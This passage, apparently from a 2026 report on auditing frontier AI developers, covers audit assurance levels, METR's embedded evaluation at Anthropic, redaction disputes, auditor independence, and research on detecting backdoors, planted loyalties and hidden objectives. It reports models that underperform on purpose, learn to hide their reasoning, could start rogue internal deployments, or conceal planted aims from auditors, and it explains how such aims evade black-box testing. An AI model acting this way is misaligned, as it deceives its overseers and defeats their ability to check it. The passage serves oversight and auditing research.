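| AAL-2, moderate | Gray-box access to key systems; samples of training logs and data; records of computing power; safety documents; interviews in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Several months; $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment in standard methods and protection of secrets |
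| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models; training data; internal messages about safety; authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several years; several million dollars a year | Very difficult; possibly early 2027 with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware, short-notice inspections and several independent audit teams with full access | That nobody has a wholly new method of evasion or an unknown way to break well-studied cryptography | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Infeasible; possibly late 2027 with heavy investment |

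In one of the first AAL-1 audits, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR examined the company's method and evidence and read an unredacted version of a related document, so it could comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. In pilots of this kind up to January 2026, evaluators typically got some of the model's written reasoning, a limited set of documents, private assurances from the company, and access to the model through the ordinary programming interface. They had interviewed one member of staff.

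The first two levels mostly catch mistakes and carelessness. At AAL-2, an auditor can discover that a company ignored its own release procedure or published only its favorable test results, but may miss a system the company deliberately kept out of its records. AAL-3 would expose most concealment, but *Frontier AI Auditing* concedes that people who expect the company to exploit every opening would not rely on it when the stakes are very high. Only AAL-4 aims to rule out material deception. It is modeled on arms-control verification, where each side assumes the other will cheat if it can.

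The public suspects deception, but the audits that companies can buy today largely assume that companies are honest. The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Both would improve on self-assessment, but neither would settle whether a company is lying.

How much a passed audit should raise a listener's belief that a developer is sincere depends on what the listener suspects instead. Suppose an honest AAL-2 auditor passes 95% of sincere developers, 10% of careless ones and 90% of those that deliberately hide something (these figures are again invented). Two listeners each start with a 20% belief that a developer is sincere. The first thinks that if the developer isn't sincere, it is careless, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.10, or 9.5, and raises belief to 70%. The second thinks the alternative is deliberate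 concealment, so the ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, and belief rises to 21%. Both listeners know that nobody has captured the auditor, but the second learns little from the pass because the auditor wasn't looking for deliberate concealment.

Financial auditing has long had this problem. Investors tend to believe that a clean audit means no fraud, but the auditor has promised only reasonable assurance. The profession calls the difference the expectations gap. Audits have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud, as at Enron and Wirecard. *Frontier AI Auditing* concludes that an audit regime should either openly exclude some kinds of deception from its scope or give auditors unusually deep access. The industry's own body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), is more modest still, saying that outside assessments "may help to confirm or build confidence in safety claims" in appropriate contexts.

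### One claim at three levels

Suppose a developer states that none of the models it uses internally can carry out a new kind of cyberattack without human help. The public cannot test this claim because those models are not on sale. An auditor would break the claim into four subclaims: the list of models in internal use is complete, the company has tested every model on it, the tests revealed everything the models can do, and nothing has changed since.

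Now suppose the claim is false because a research team is using a new model that is over the threshold. Either the team forgot to register it, or executives told the team to keep it off the list.

**At AAL-1**, the auditor receives the list and a signed statement that it is complete. The auditor spends three weeks testing the listed models on hacking tasks and asks a few senior staff about who approves internal use. All the listed models fall short of the threshold, so the auditor truthfully reports that testing found no evidence of a model above it. In both versions of the story, the auditor misses the unlisted model unless somebody happens to mention it.

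**At AAL-2**, the auditor has several months. They rerun the company's hacking evaluations, now with every safeguard removed, to see whether the company tested its models properly. They also examine the models' workings more closely, which may reveal whether one underperformed on purpose. The auditor samples the records of computing power and asks engineers in different departments which models they use. If the team merely forgot to register its model, the records will still include the model's jobs, and the auditor has a fair chance of finding an entry that matches nothing on the list. But if executives hid the model, they could have its jobs logged under another name, and the auditor would probably miss it because they work from the company's own records.

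**At AAL-4**, the auditor starts from the chips instead of the list of declared models. Secured hardware and tamper-evident logs show what the company's machines were running, and the auditor looks for computing that the declared models don't account for. Several teams that share no dependencies repeat the checks. They inspect data centers at short notice and take some hardware apart to look for tampering, and employees who report undeclared computing can claim a bounty. To keep a model hidden, executives would have to defeat the hardware and the inspectors as well as keep everyone on the team silent.

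Some doubt would remain even with better access. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives the example of someone carrying a model's weights out of a data center on a USB stick, an act that is tiny, hard to detect and possibly very serious. If the company runs the copied model on chips that the auditors don't know about, the auditors' records will still show no discrepancy. Better access also cannot make a vague threshold precise. Two auditors who have seen everything may disagree about whether an attack was "new" or how much human help the model had.

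### Whether there is anything precise enough to audit

Developers seldom make claims as definite as that one. Ajeya Cotra, who herself works on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is premature to talk of verifying and auditing companies' claims about the risk that people lose control of AI systems. She considers those claims too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and adds that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on a test of its alignment (how far its aims match its developer's) only because training taught it to do well on such tests.

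*Frontier AI Auditing* admits much of this. It notes that claims about how well safeguards work are often vague, which is partly why outsiders have so far mostly measured models rather than confirmed particular statements. It responds that auditors should also apply outside standards, and that disclosure laws can force companies to make claims worth auditing. This works for information security, where standards exist, but much less well for loss of control, because in Cotra's view the industry lacks the shared understanding needed even to discuss standards.

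Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce evidence. They would form hypotheses about a risk, find inventive ways to test them, and publish as much of the data and reasoning as they can. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators were not lying, but would no longer have to trust their judgment on hard scientific questions. Published evidence would also let readers see which evaluators are competent and make it harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly ones. METR tried to work this way when it investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It published an appendix on its methods, but not its prompts or code.

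Published evidence is more useful to a doubter than a bare verdict, because a hostile expert can look for holes in it. It helps less against a company that controls what investigators see, because they can publish only what they were able to find. Cotra's objection also doesn't apply to every stated intention. An auditor can check precise matters, such as when a training run began, which customers are exempt from a filter and how many chips a company owns, without any science of loss of control.

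### Documents, people and the experts' conditions

Another complaint is that auditors ask for the wrong things. For *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at a Cambridge research center on existential risk who by his own count has audited about 30 AI companies. In Chiodo's experience, auditors with a million documents get no more done than those with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he says. He also holds that an audit team must include every role on the development team, because nobody can audit a role that the audit team lacks.

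He is probably right about people, especially when the worry is deception. A company can give an auditor masses of accurate but useless files, or draft a false memo, but it would find it much harder to get forty engineers to tell the same false story in separate interviews. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes interviews at every assurance level, but the auditor speaks only to key staff at AAL-1 and can't question everyone relevant until AAL-3. It also proposes that a lead auditor hire specialist subcontractors and answer for the whole result. That would fill the missing roles if enough specialists exist who don't already work for the companies. To enlarge the pool, it suggests training academics, including graduate students.

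More than 100 researchers and heads of organizations set out what they think evaluators need in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of September 18. Several AI executives had just called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. The signatories, among them the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, welcomed the idea but said that such evaluations would be credible only under at least five conditions:

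- The evaluators are independent of the company and keep full editorial control.
- Each company takes in several evaluation organizations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access.
- The company cannot retaliate over unwelcome findings, whether by lawsuit or by cutting off funds.
- Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

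The letter lists requirements, and its signatories do not claim that checking is impossible. Many of them run or work for evaluation groups, so they are also setting terms for work they hope to do. That is a reason to look closely at the conditions on independence and funding, but it gives little reason to doubt that an evaluator needs access. Some of the conditions are already contract terms in a standard called AEF-1, and the forum lists METR and two other evaluators as early adopters.

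Employee-level access would take evaluators well past AAL-1, but they could still miss fraud by executives. The letter compares evaluators with the senior staff who assess risk, so if executives hide a model from those staff, evaluators with the same access will not see it either. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions the possibility of giving embedded auditors more access than ordinary employees have, and points to the inspectors whom US regulators place in nuclear plants and the largest banks.

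Companies have not yet shown that they will grant even the lesser version. Sam Altman had said that OpenAI would give outside researchers "employee level" access to evaluate safety. When the company announced a pilot program in November, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the program's terms appeared much more restrictive.

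## Who appoints and pays auditors, and who decides what the public reads

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still depends on it for access, and a developer that grants access usually keeps some say over what the evaluator publishes. METR has worked with most of the leading developers and has described how their terms affected its reports. It is funded by donations, and according to its *Updates*, donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and that it refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It does use large numbers of free tokens, the units of text developers use to measure and charge for use of their models.

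### How METR's terms changed

Under some of its early agreements, METR had to submit its evaluation reports to the developer for review and approval. In 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. A nondisclosure agreement gave Anthropic the right to review the text before publication, but METR reported in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Anthropic changed nothing. Both sides understood that Anthropic's review was meant to prevent leaks, not to approve METR's conclusions, but that understanding was informal.

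METR's questions led Anthropic to improve its own report. METR asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalized the model for what it wrote in its reasoning. Such penalties can teach a model to hide its reasons. Anthropic first answered that the pressure from such penalties had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR could describe this episode but could not publish Anthropic's answers to the list.

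From February 16 to March 16, 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model, with access to the model's raw written reasoning, and shared confidential information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could redact or anonymize information about themselves. Until they approved the use of that information, they could also leave the pilot without anyone announcing it.

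In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledged that these terms affected the text. Companies removed some interesting details that supported its main claims, and METR flagged a removal only if it judged the material highly relevant to its conclusions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions because it needed to stay on good terms with the companies. One reader commented below the summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It stands by its conclusions.

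The right to leave silently may matter more than the redactions, because it lets a company discard a bad result. Suppose again that an honest evaluator passes 95% of sincere developers and 10% of insincere ones. If a developer can hire five such evaluators, with independent errors, and publish only a pass, an insincere developer will get at least one pass 41% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a published pass then falls from 9.5 to about 2.4, even though all five evaluators are honest. Naming the participants at the start would prevent this by revealing who dropped out. Readers of the pilot report know that four companies stayed to the end, but they cannot tell whether a fifth dropped out.

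Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that six METR employees had moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. It argues that some safety information would help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore prefers to show the evidence to a few outsiders and let them publish their reasoning.

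### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The fullest test of this arrangement so far began before the October announcement. METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or roughly six months of one person's work. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyze the data.

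*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, by the commentator Brinsa (2026), says METR got more access than it had expected. METR saw test scores for unreleased Anthropic models and the dates when most employees got access to them. An outsider who watches only public launches misses the period when a developer is already using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself.

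METR published its results on November 5. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate rests partly on an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analyses of the same data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its models' abilities, or its models were less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

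METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Much of the remaining evidence was weak. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Faster individual work may not speed up research by the same amount, because a researcher who sets up experiments in an afternoon may still have to wait weeks for a training run.

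On the same day, METR published a critique of Anthropic's August risk report, having read both the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly already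 crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public sentence left out a doubt that Anthropic had written down in private, so nobody could have made this criticism from the public report alone. The sentence was not clearly false, since Anthropic's best estimate was below 2.

### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing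 what they covered.

Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, gave the same reason for the redactions and conceded that they made METR's work harder to check. In 2025, METR had examined the redactions in Anthropic's sabotage report and found them justified on balance. This time, Brinsa notes, METR passed on the company's reason without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal."

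On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British parliamentary committee on business, innovation, science and trade, sent a letter to Pip White, who heads Anthropic's operations in the UK and Ireland. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Byrne asked for the complete text of the METR report by December 4, or else an explanation of each redaction.

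White refused on the day of the deadline. In a letter headed *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, she wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. She said the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but she did not address each redaction separately. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," she wrote, calling it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

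Byrne replied within hours. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still give it to his committee in confidence. He added that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI developers put competition ahead of public safety. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

Byrne's argument is the stronger one. Anthropic has a good reason to keep the evidence out of a public document, but that reason doesn't explain why members of Parliament may not read it in private, when METR's staff already have. Anthropic could answer that every additional reader adds a risk of leaks, and that a committee is not set up to guard industrial secrets. Even METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But White did not make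 that argument. Sincere and insincere companies could both be expected to refuse on commercial grounds, so the refusal gives a doubter very little evidence about Anthropic's motives.

METR had internal data, the private version of the risk report and conversations with staff, but it still had to trust that Anthropic's records were complete. The committee, whose job is to scrutinize the industry, had the public version of METR's assessment and a one-page letter. The public had the same version of the assessment, though many people probably saw only a headline about it. An Associated Press story, which Scripps News carried as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), summarized METR's finding as development moving "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier.

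Redaction also undercuts the openness that METR's own staff want. Cotra argues that companies learn about each other's safety practices mainly through public documents, because sharing them privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. Publishing without redaction would also reveal research secrets to competitors, which Anthropic fears. Cotra accepts that evaluators will never be able to publish everything.

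### Whether embedded evaluators stay independent

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every leading developer embed outside evaluators, giving them continuing, employee-like access. The evaluators could then check whether the developer kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished product. He called this the key step in making it possible to verify any promise to slow down, and compared it with banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

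In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, mainly because the two organizations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic can also end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank supervisor works for a government that can punish the bank. Gyges also doubts that an organization of about 35 people can keep track of a company with thousands.

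The criticism about money is weaker, because METR has large donations from elsewhere and could probably buy at least some of the tokens it needs. Gyges is still right that refusing cash while accepting free tokens worth millions is not full financial independence. Gyges also traces part of METR's funding through the RAND Corporation to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, but admits having no proof that anyone intended the money to reach METR.

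The comparison with banks also makes government supervision look better than it is. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review how it supervised banks. In his *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009), Beim found that the New York Fed's examiners had become too deferential to the banks they oversaw. Government salaries and legal powers had not prevented this. Daily contact itself seems to be a problem, and it is hard for AI evaluators to avoid because they have to get to know engineers to get candid answers from them.

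METR's defenders can point to its published criticism of Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It found that the company's survey of how staff used its model provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of the sample size, the coarse questions and how Anthropic framed them. It also criticized the August report later that year. If a captured checker never reports anything unwelcome, as the simple model of capture set out earlier assumes, findings like these would convince even a skeptic that METR was honest.

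Capture can be subtler than that. A friendly evaluator might criticize a company's reasoning and still endorse its conclusion, and METR agreed with Anthropic in both 2025 and November 2026 that the catastrophic risk it had examined was low. Some findings that seem unwelcome may also suit the company. White cited the acceleration in support of Amodei's call to slow the industry down, so a skeptic could see METR's headline figure as helpful to Anthropic. The comparison of the public and private risk reports is harder to explain this way, because it made Anthropic look less candid and didn't help its policy arguments. It is probably the best evidence so far that an evaluator with inside access can remain willing to embarrass the company that gave it that access.

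But METR's record is evidence only about METR. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with several other organizations, including Hugging Face. It says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine, but Anthropic decides who meets its criteria. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September the company declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. A company that can choose its examiners has some control over the result, even if every examiner it chooses is honest.

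Other developers have generally offered less. OpenAI let a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spend three weeks attacking the system it uses to monitor its internal AI agents. They found several new weaknesses. METR had done the same at Anthropic in March. Google and Meta took part in the 2026 pilot. METR lists Amazon as a past partner but not xAI, although xAI promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators when it signed the voluntary White House accord.

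### Other ways to choose and pay an auditor

Financial auditing and environmental inspection offer several alternatives to an auditor who stays at the company's pleasure.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial audit | The company | The company | An auditor who reports bad news may lose the client |
| Donor-funded evaluator, such as METR | The company, by granting access | Donors | The company can end the access |
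| Licensed evaluators | The company, from an approved list | Usually the company | The company can pick the most lenient name on the list |
| Public auditor of auditors | The company | The company, plus a levy for the overseer | The overseer usually finds a bad audit only afterwards |
| Pooled fund | A regulator or other third party, for instance by lot | All the companies, through a levy | Whoever runs the fund can be captured |

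The US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to oversee auditors. The board inspects a sample of accounting firms' audits and can fine the firms or bar them from the work. A similar body for AI could read an unredacted assessment and tell the public whether the evidence supported the conclusions and whether the redactions were fair. This would partly answer Byrne's objection without giving secrets to rivals. Skeptics would have to trust the new body, but it could keep working without Anthropic's goodwill.

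The best evidence for pooled funds comes from Gujarat, a state in western India where many factories have to hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues ran an experiment there with the state's environmental regulator, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Under the usual system, in which each plant chose and paid its own auditor, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% actually did. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the plants responded by polluting less.

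The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the common fund and how much from the repeat measurements. It is also much easier to remeasure a smokestack's emissions than to repeat a judgment about whether a company's research has sped up. Gujarat had plenty of auditors, whereas only a handful of groups can assess the most advanced AI models, and assigning them at random would sometimes give a biosecurity specialist the job of studying training compute. Even so, the experiment shows that the same profession reported far more honestly once the client no longer chose and paid the auditor.

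No American law yet applies this lesson to AI, though Illinois has gone furthest. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the act signed there in July as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The requirement takes effect in 2028, and until then outside audits in the state will depend on what developers agree to.

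At the federal level, developers are helping to write the rules for their own evaluators. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would not require evaluators to have a license, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Amodei has since called for a law that would require outside testing and place evaluators inside the leading companies. Such a law would stop a developer from dismissing all its evaluators, but the developer could still replace a troublesome evaluator with a friendlier one unless the law also took away its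 power to choose them.

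## Testing a model for aims its developer did not disclose

Even an evaluator that no developer can dismiss needs a way to find aims that the developer left out of its documents. Several developers publish a long document on how their models should behave, which OpenAI calls a model specification and Anthropic calls a constitution. These documents state a training goal, and anyone can compare them with what the model does.

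### From the text to the model

Staff must turn a constitution into the examples and scoring rules used in post-training, and the finished model then gets questions that nobody wrote an example for. The model's behavior can depart from the constitution at either step. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) acknowledges that the constitution outlines the intended values only broadly, and that no document can anticipate every value that might emerge in millions of conversations. The company instead tries to cultivate "good judgment" that the model can apply in context.

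Doubters will usually learn more from testing what a specification forbids than from testing the character it describes. A tester can check a rule against special treatment for the developer's own products by asking the model for advice about the developer's product and a rival's in the same words, then comparing the answers. A promise of good judgment is much harder to test because no transcript can refute it.

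A model may depart from the text because its training failed or because somebody wanted it to. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026) describes a case from July 2025, when Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, turned out to be consulting Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behavior and said it was an unintended result of information the model had about its own origins. That explanation is plausible, but users could have seen the same answers if xAI had deliberately trained the model to defer to Musk.

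### Secret loyalties

Under the agenda's definition, a model has a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally caused it to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to the people who operate, audit or use it. The actor could be a state or a company, and *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* explicitly includes an executive at an AI company. Some loyalties would be narrow, so that one phrase triggers one fixed action. In the broadest kind, the model would look for chances to help the actor in every conversation and work out for itself how to do so.

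*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) ranks planted behaviors by sophistication. A general political slant is the crudest, and ordinary evaluations detect it fairly easily. Backdoors, which are hidden responses to a trigger, are harder to find and already feasible. Banerjee and Aarne judged in June 2026 that models were not yet aware enough of their situation or independent enough to scheme on someone's behalf, but might soon be.

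People who distrust a developer worry most about a model that secretly favors its maker, for instance by playing down the case for AI regulation when a legislator's staff ask for a briefing. But a secret loyalty would not always be evidence of the developer's bad faith, because a foreign intelligence service or a single employee could have tampered with the training data. The developer's published training goal would then be sincere, even though the model did not match it.

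A government might also want a model that is loyal to it. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, in *Conflict of interest*, point out that every US body currently positioned to evaluate the leading models belongs to the executive branch, which also controls contracts and chip export licenses that developers need. Those bodies have good reason to look for loyalty to a company or a foreign power, but much less reason to look for loyalty to the president's own officials. *Conflict of interest* argues that Congress should create its own evaluator.

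### Questioning the model

To test behavior against a specification, an auditor picks a sentence from it, writes scenarios in which obeying and disobeying that sentence lead to different answers, runs each scenario many times and scores the results. A test for loyalty also needs matched controls, which repeat the same request with only the developer's name changed, because a model that praises its developer may praise everyone else too.

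Rare behavior is the main difficulty. If a hidden aim affects a fraction f of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n randomly chosen ones is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If an undisclosed aim shows in one conversation in 10,000, a tester who asks 1,000 questions has about a 10% chance of seeing it, and would need about 30,000 questions for a 95% chance. The tester must still recognize a slanted answer on sight.

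An auditor who knows roughly what to look for can do better than one who asks random questions, but perhaps not by much. For *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built fairly small models that favored one politician under narrow conditions and otherwise acted as ordinary assistants. The three main models showed the favoritism in about 70% of conversations that met the conditions and in 2.5% or fewer of similar conversations that did not.

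Lamerton and Roger then tried five fixed ways of questioning seven versions of the model. When the questions did not draw on knowledge of the politician's name, none of 3,150 answers revealed the loyalty, even when the auditor knew what triggered it. When the questions did use the name, the best method revealed the loyalty in 17% of answers from one version, but most combinations of method and version still revealed nothing.

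These per-answer rates understate what a persistent auditor would learn, since five revealing answers out of thirty are plenty of evidence. The hard part was guessing whom the model served. People who suspect a developer of making its model loyal to the company already have a name to test, so they are somewhat better placed than an auditor looking for any loyalty at all.

### Searching the training data

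People usually plant an aim in a model with training examples, which an auditor can look for. Lamerton and Roger had a small Anthropic model read 100 random training conversations from each of their data mixtures and rate how concerning each one was. The model picked out planted examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, but it raised more false alarms as the planted examples became rarer.

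In practice the planted share could be far smaller. Banerjee and Aarne cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion weights. If those 250 documents sat among 100 million others (an invented figure), an auditor who read a random 100,000 would have a 78% chance of seeing none of them. An automated filter can scan every document, but *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that some harmless-looking data can pass on a trait without mentioning that trait.

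Searching the training data is also much better at catching an intruder than at catching the developer, because the developer supplies the data. A company that planted an aim on purpose could remove the evidence from the copy it hands over. To rule that out, the auditor would need proof that the weights came from training on this data and nothing else.

### Reading internal activity

While a model answers, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. An auditor who has the model's weights can study these activations. A program called a sparse autoencoder splits them into components, many of which correspond to recognizable topics. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Auditors can also add numbers to the activations to steer the model, for example toward more honest answers.

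Every model has a good deal of information about its maker, which is an obstacle for loyalty tests. An auditor has to distinguish ordinary knowledge about a company from a tendency to act on its behalf, and *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* predicts that this will be difficult.

An activation oracle built from a suspect model may miss the aim an auditor is looking for. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues, who trained one model to be fixated on Italian food and another on military submarines, then built an oracle from each. Each oracle tended to miss its own model's fixation but caught the other's. The same thing happened with 20 models trained to keep a secret word. An auditor who wants to avoid this problem by starting from a clean model may have to ask the developer for one.

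### Four teams and one hidden aim

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tried these methods together in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They gave a model the aim of pleasing the automated graders that score answers during training, whether or not this helped the user. They trained it first on documents about the graders' supposed weaknesses, then to exploit some of those weaknesses, and finally to conceal the aim when questioned.

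Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three that had the weights and the training data found it. The fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not. Dillingham and colleagues note that most outside auditors have the same access as the fourth team.

One team's single failure is weak evidence that questioning can't work, though it fits the results of Lamerton and Roger. If a developer hid an aim with similar care, outsiders using the ordinary product would probably not find it. Uncomfortably for the public, the people who could find it would be those the developer had given greater access.

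### Automated auditing agents

Human teams are expensive, and they cannot repeat an audit blind once they know the answer. Researchers have therefore built auditing agents, AI systems that question a model, form hypotheses and test them. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an agent chat, data analysis and interpretability tools and the same task as the four human teams. It succeeded only 13% of the time under realistic conditions, partly because it stuck to its early guesses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

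*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison so far, covers 56 models. Each was trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or subtly favoring Russia's interests, and to avoid admitting it. An agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each time, the agent succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

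| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus steering toward honest answers | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a helper that writes the opening words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a helper that has the model write the user's side | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that has the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

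The three best tools require ways of prompting a model that ordinary chat products don't offer, but they don't require its weights, so a developer could give auditors this access without giving away much.

Extra tools sometimes made the agent perform worse, because it chased false leads or ignored useful evidence. Results depended heavily on how thoroughly the researchers had trained a model to conceal its behavior. Across all tools, the average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

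Two of the planted behaviors resemble what a suspicious public might fear. One set of models was skeptical of AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs on one such model using chat alone, and in 14 of 16 using an activation oracle. Another set gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. Chat alone rarely exposed this behavior, but having the model write the user's side of the conversation exposed it in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, because the model repeatedly invented users who worked at Anthropic.

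These rates could mislead in either direction. The investigating agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a good auditor using one of today's much stronger models would probably do better. But the agent was told that there was something to find and was allowed ten guesses. The success rates also don't measure how often it would have reported a hidden behavior in a model that had none. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviors planted through narrow training may be easier to detect than aims that developed more diffusely.

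### Who is asking, and what the model writes down

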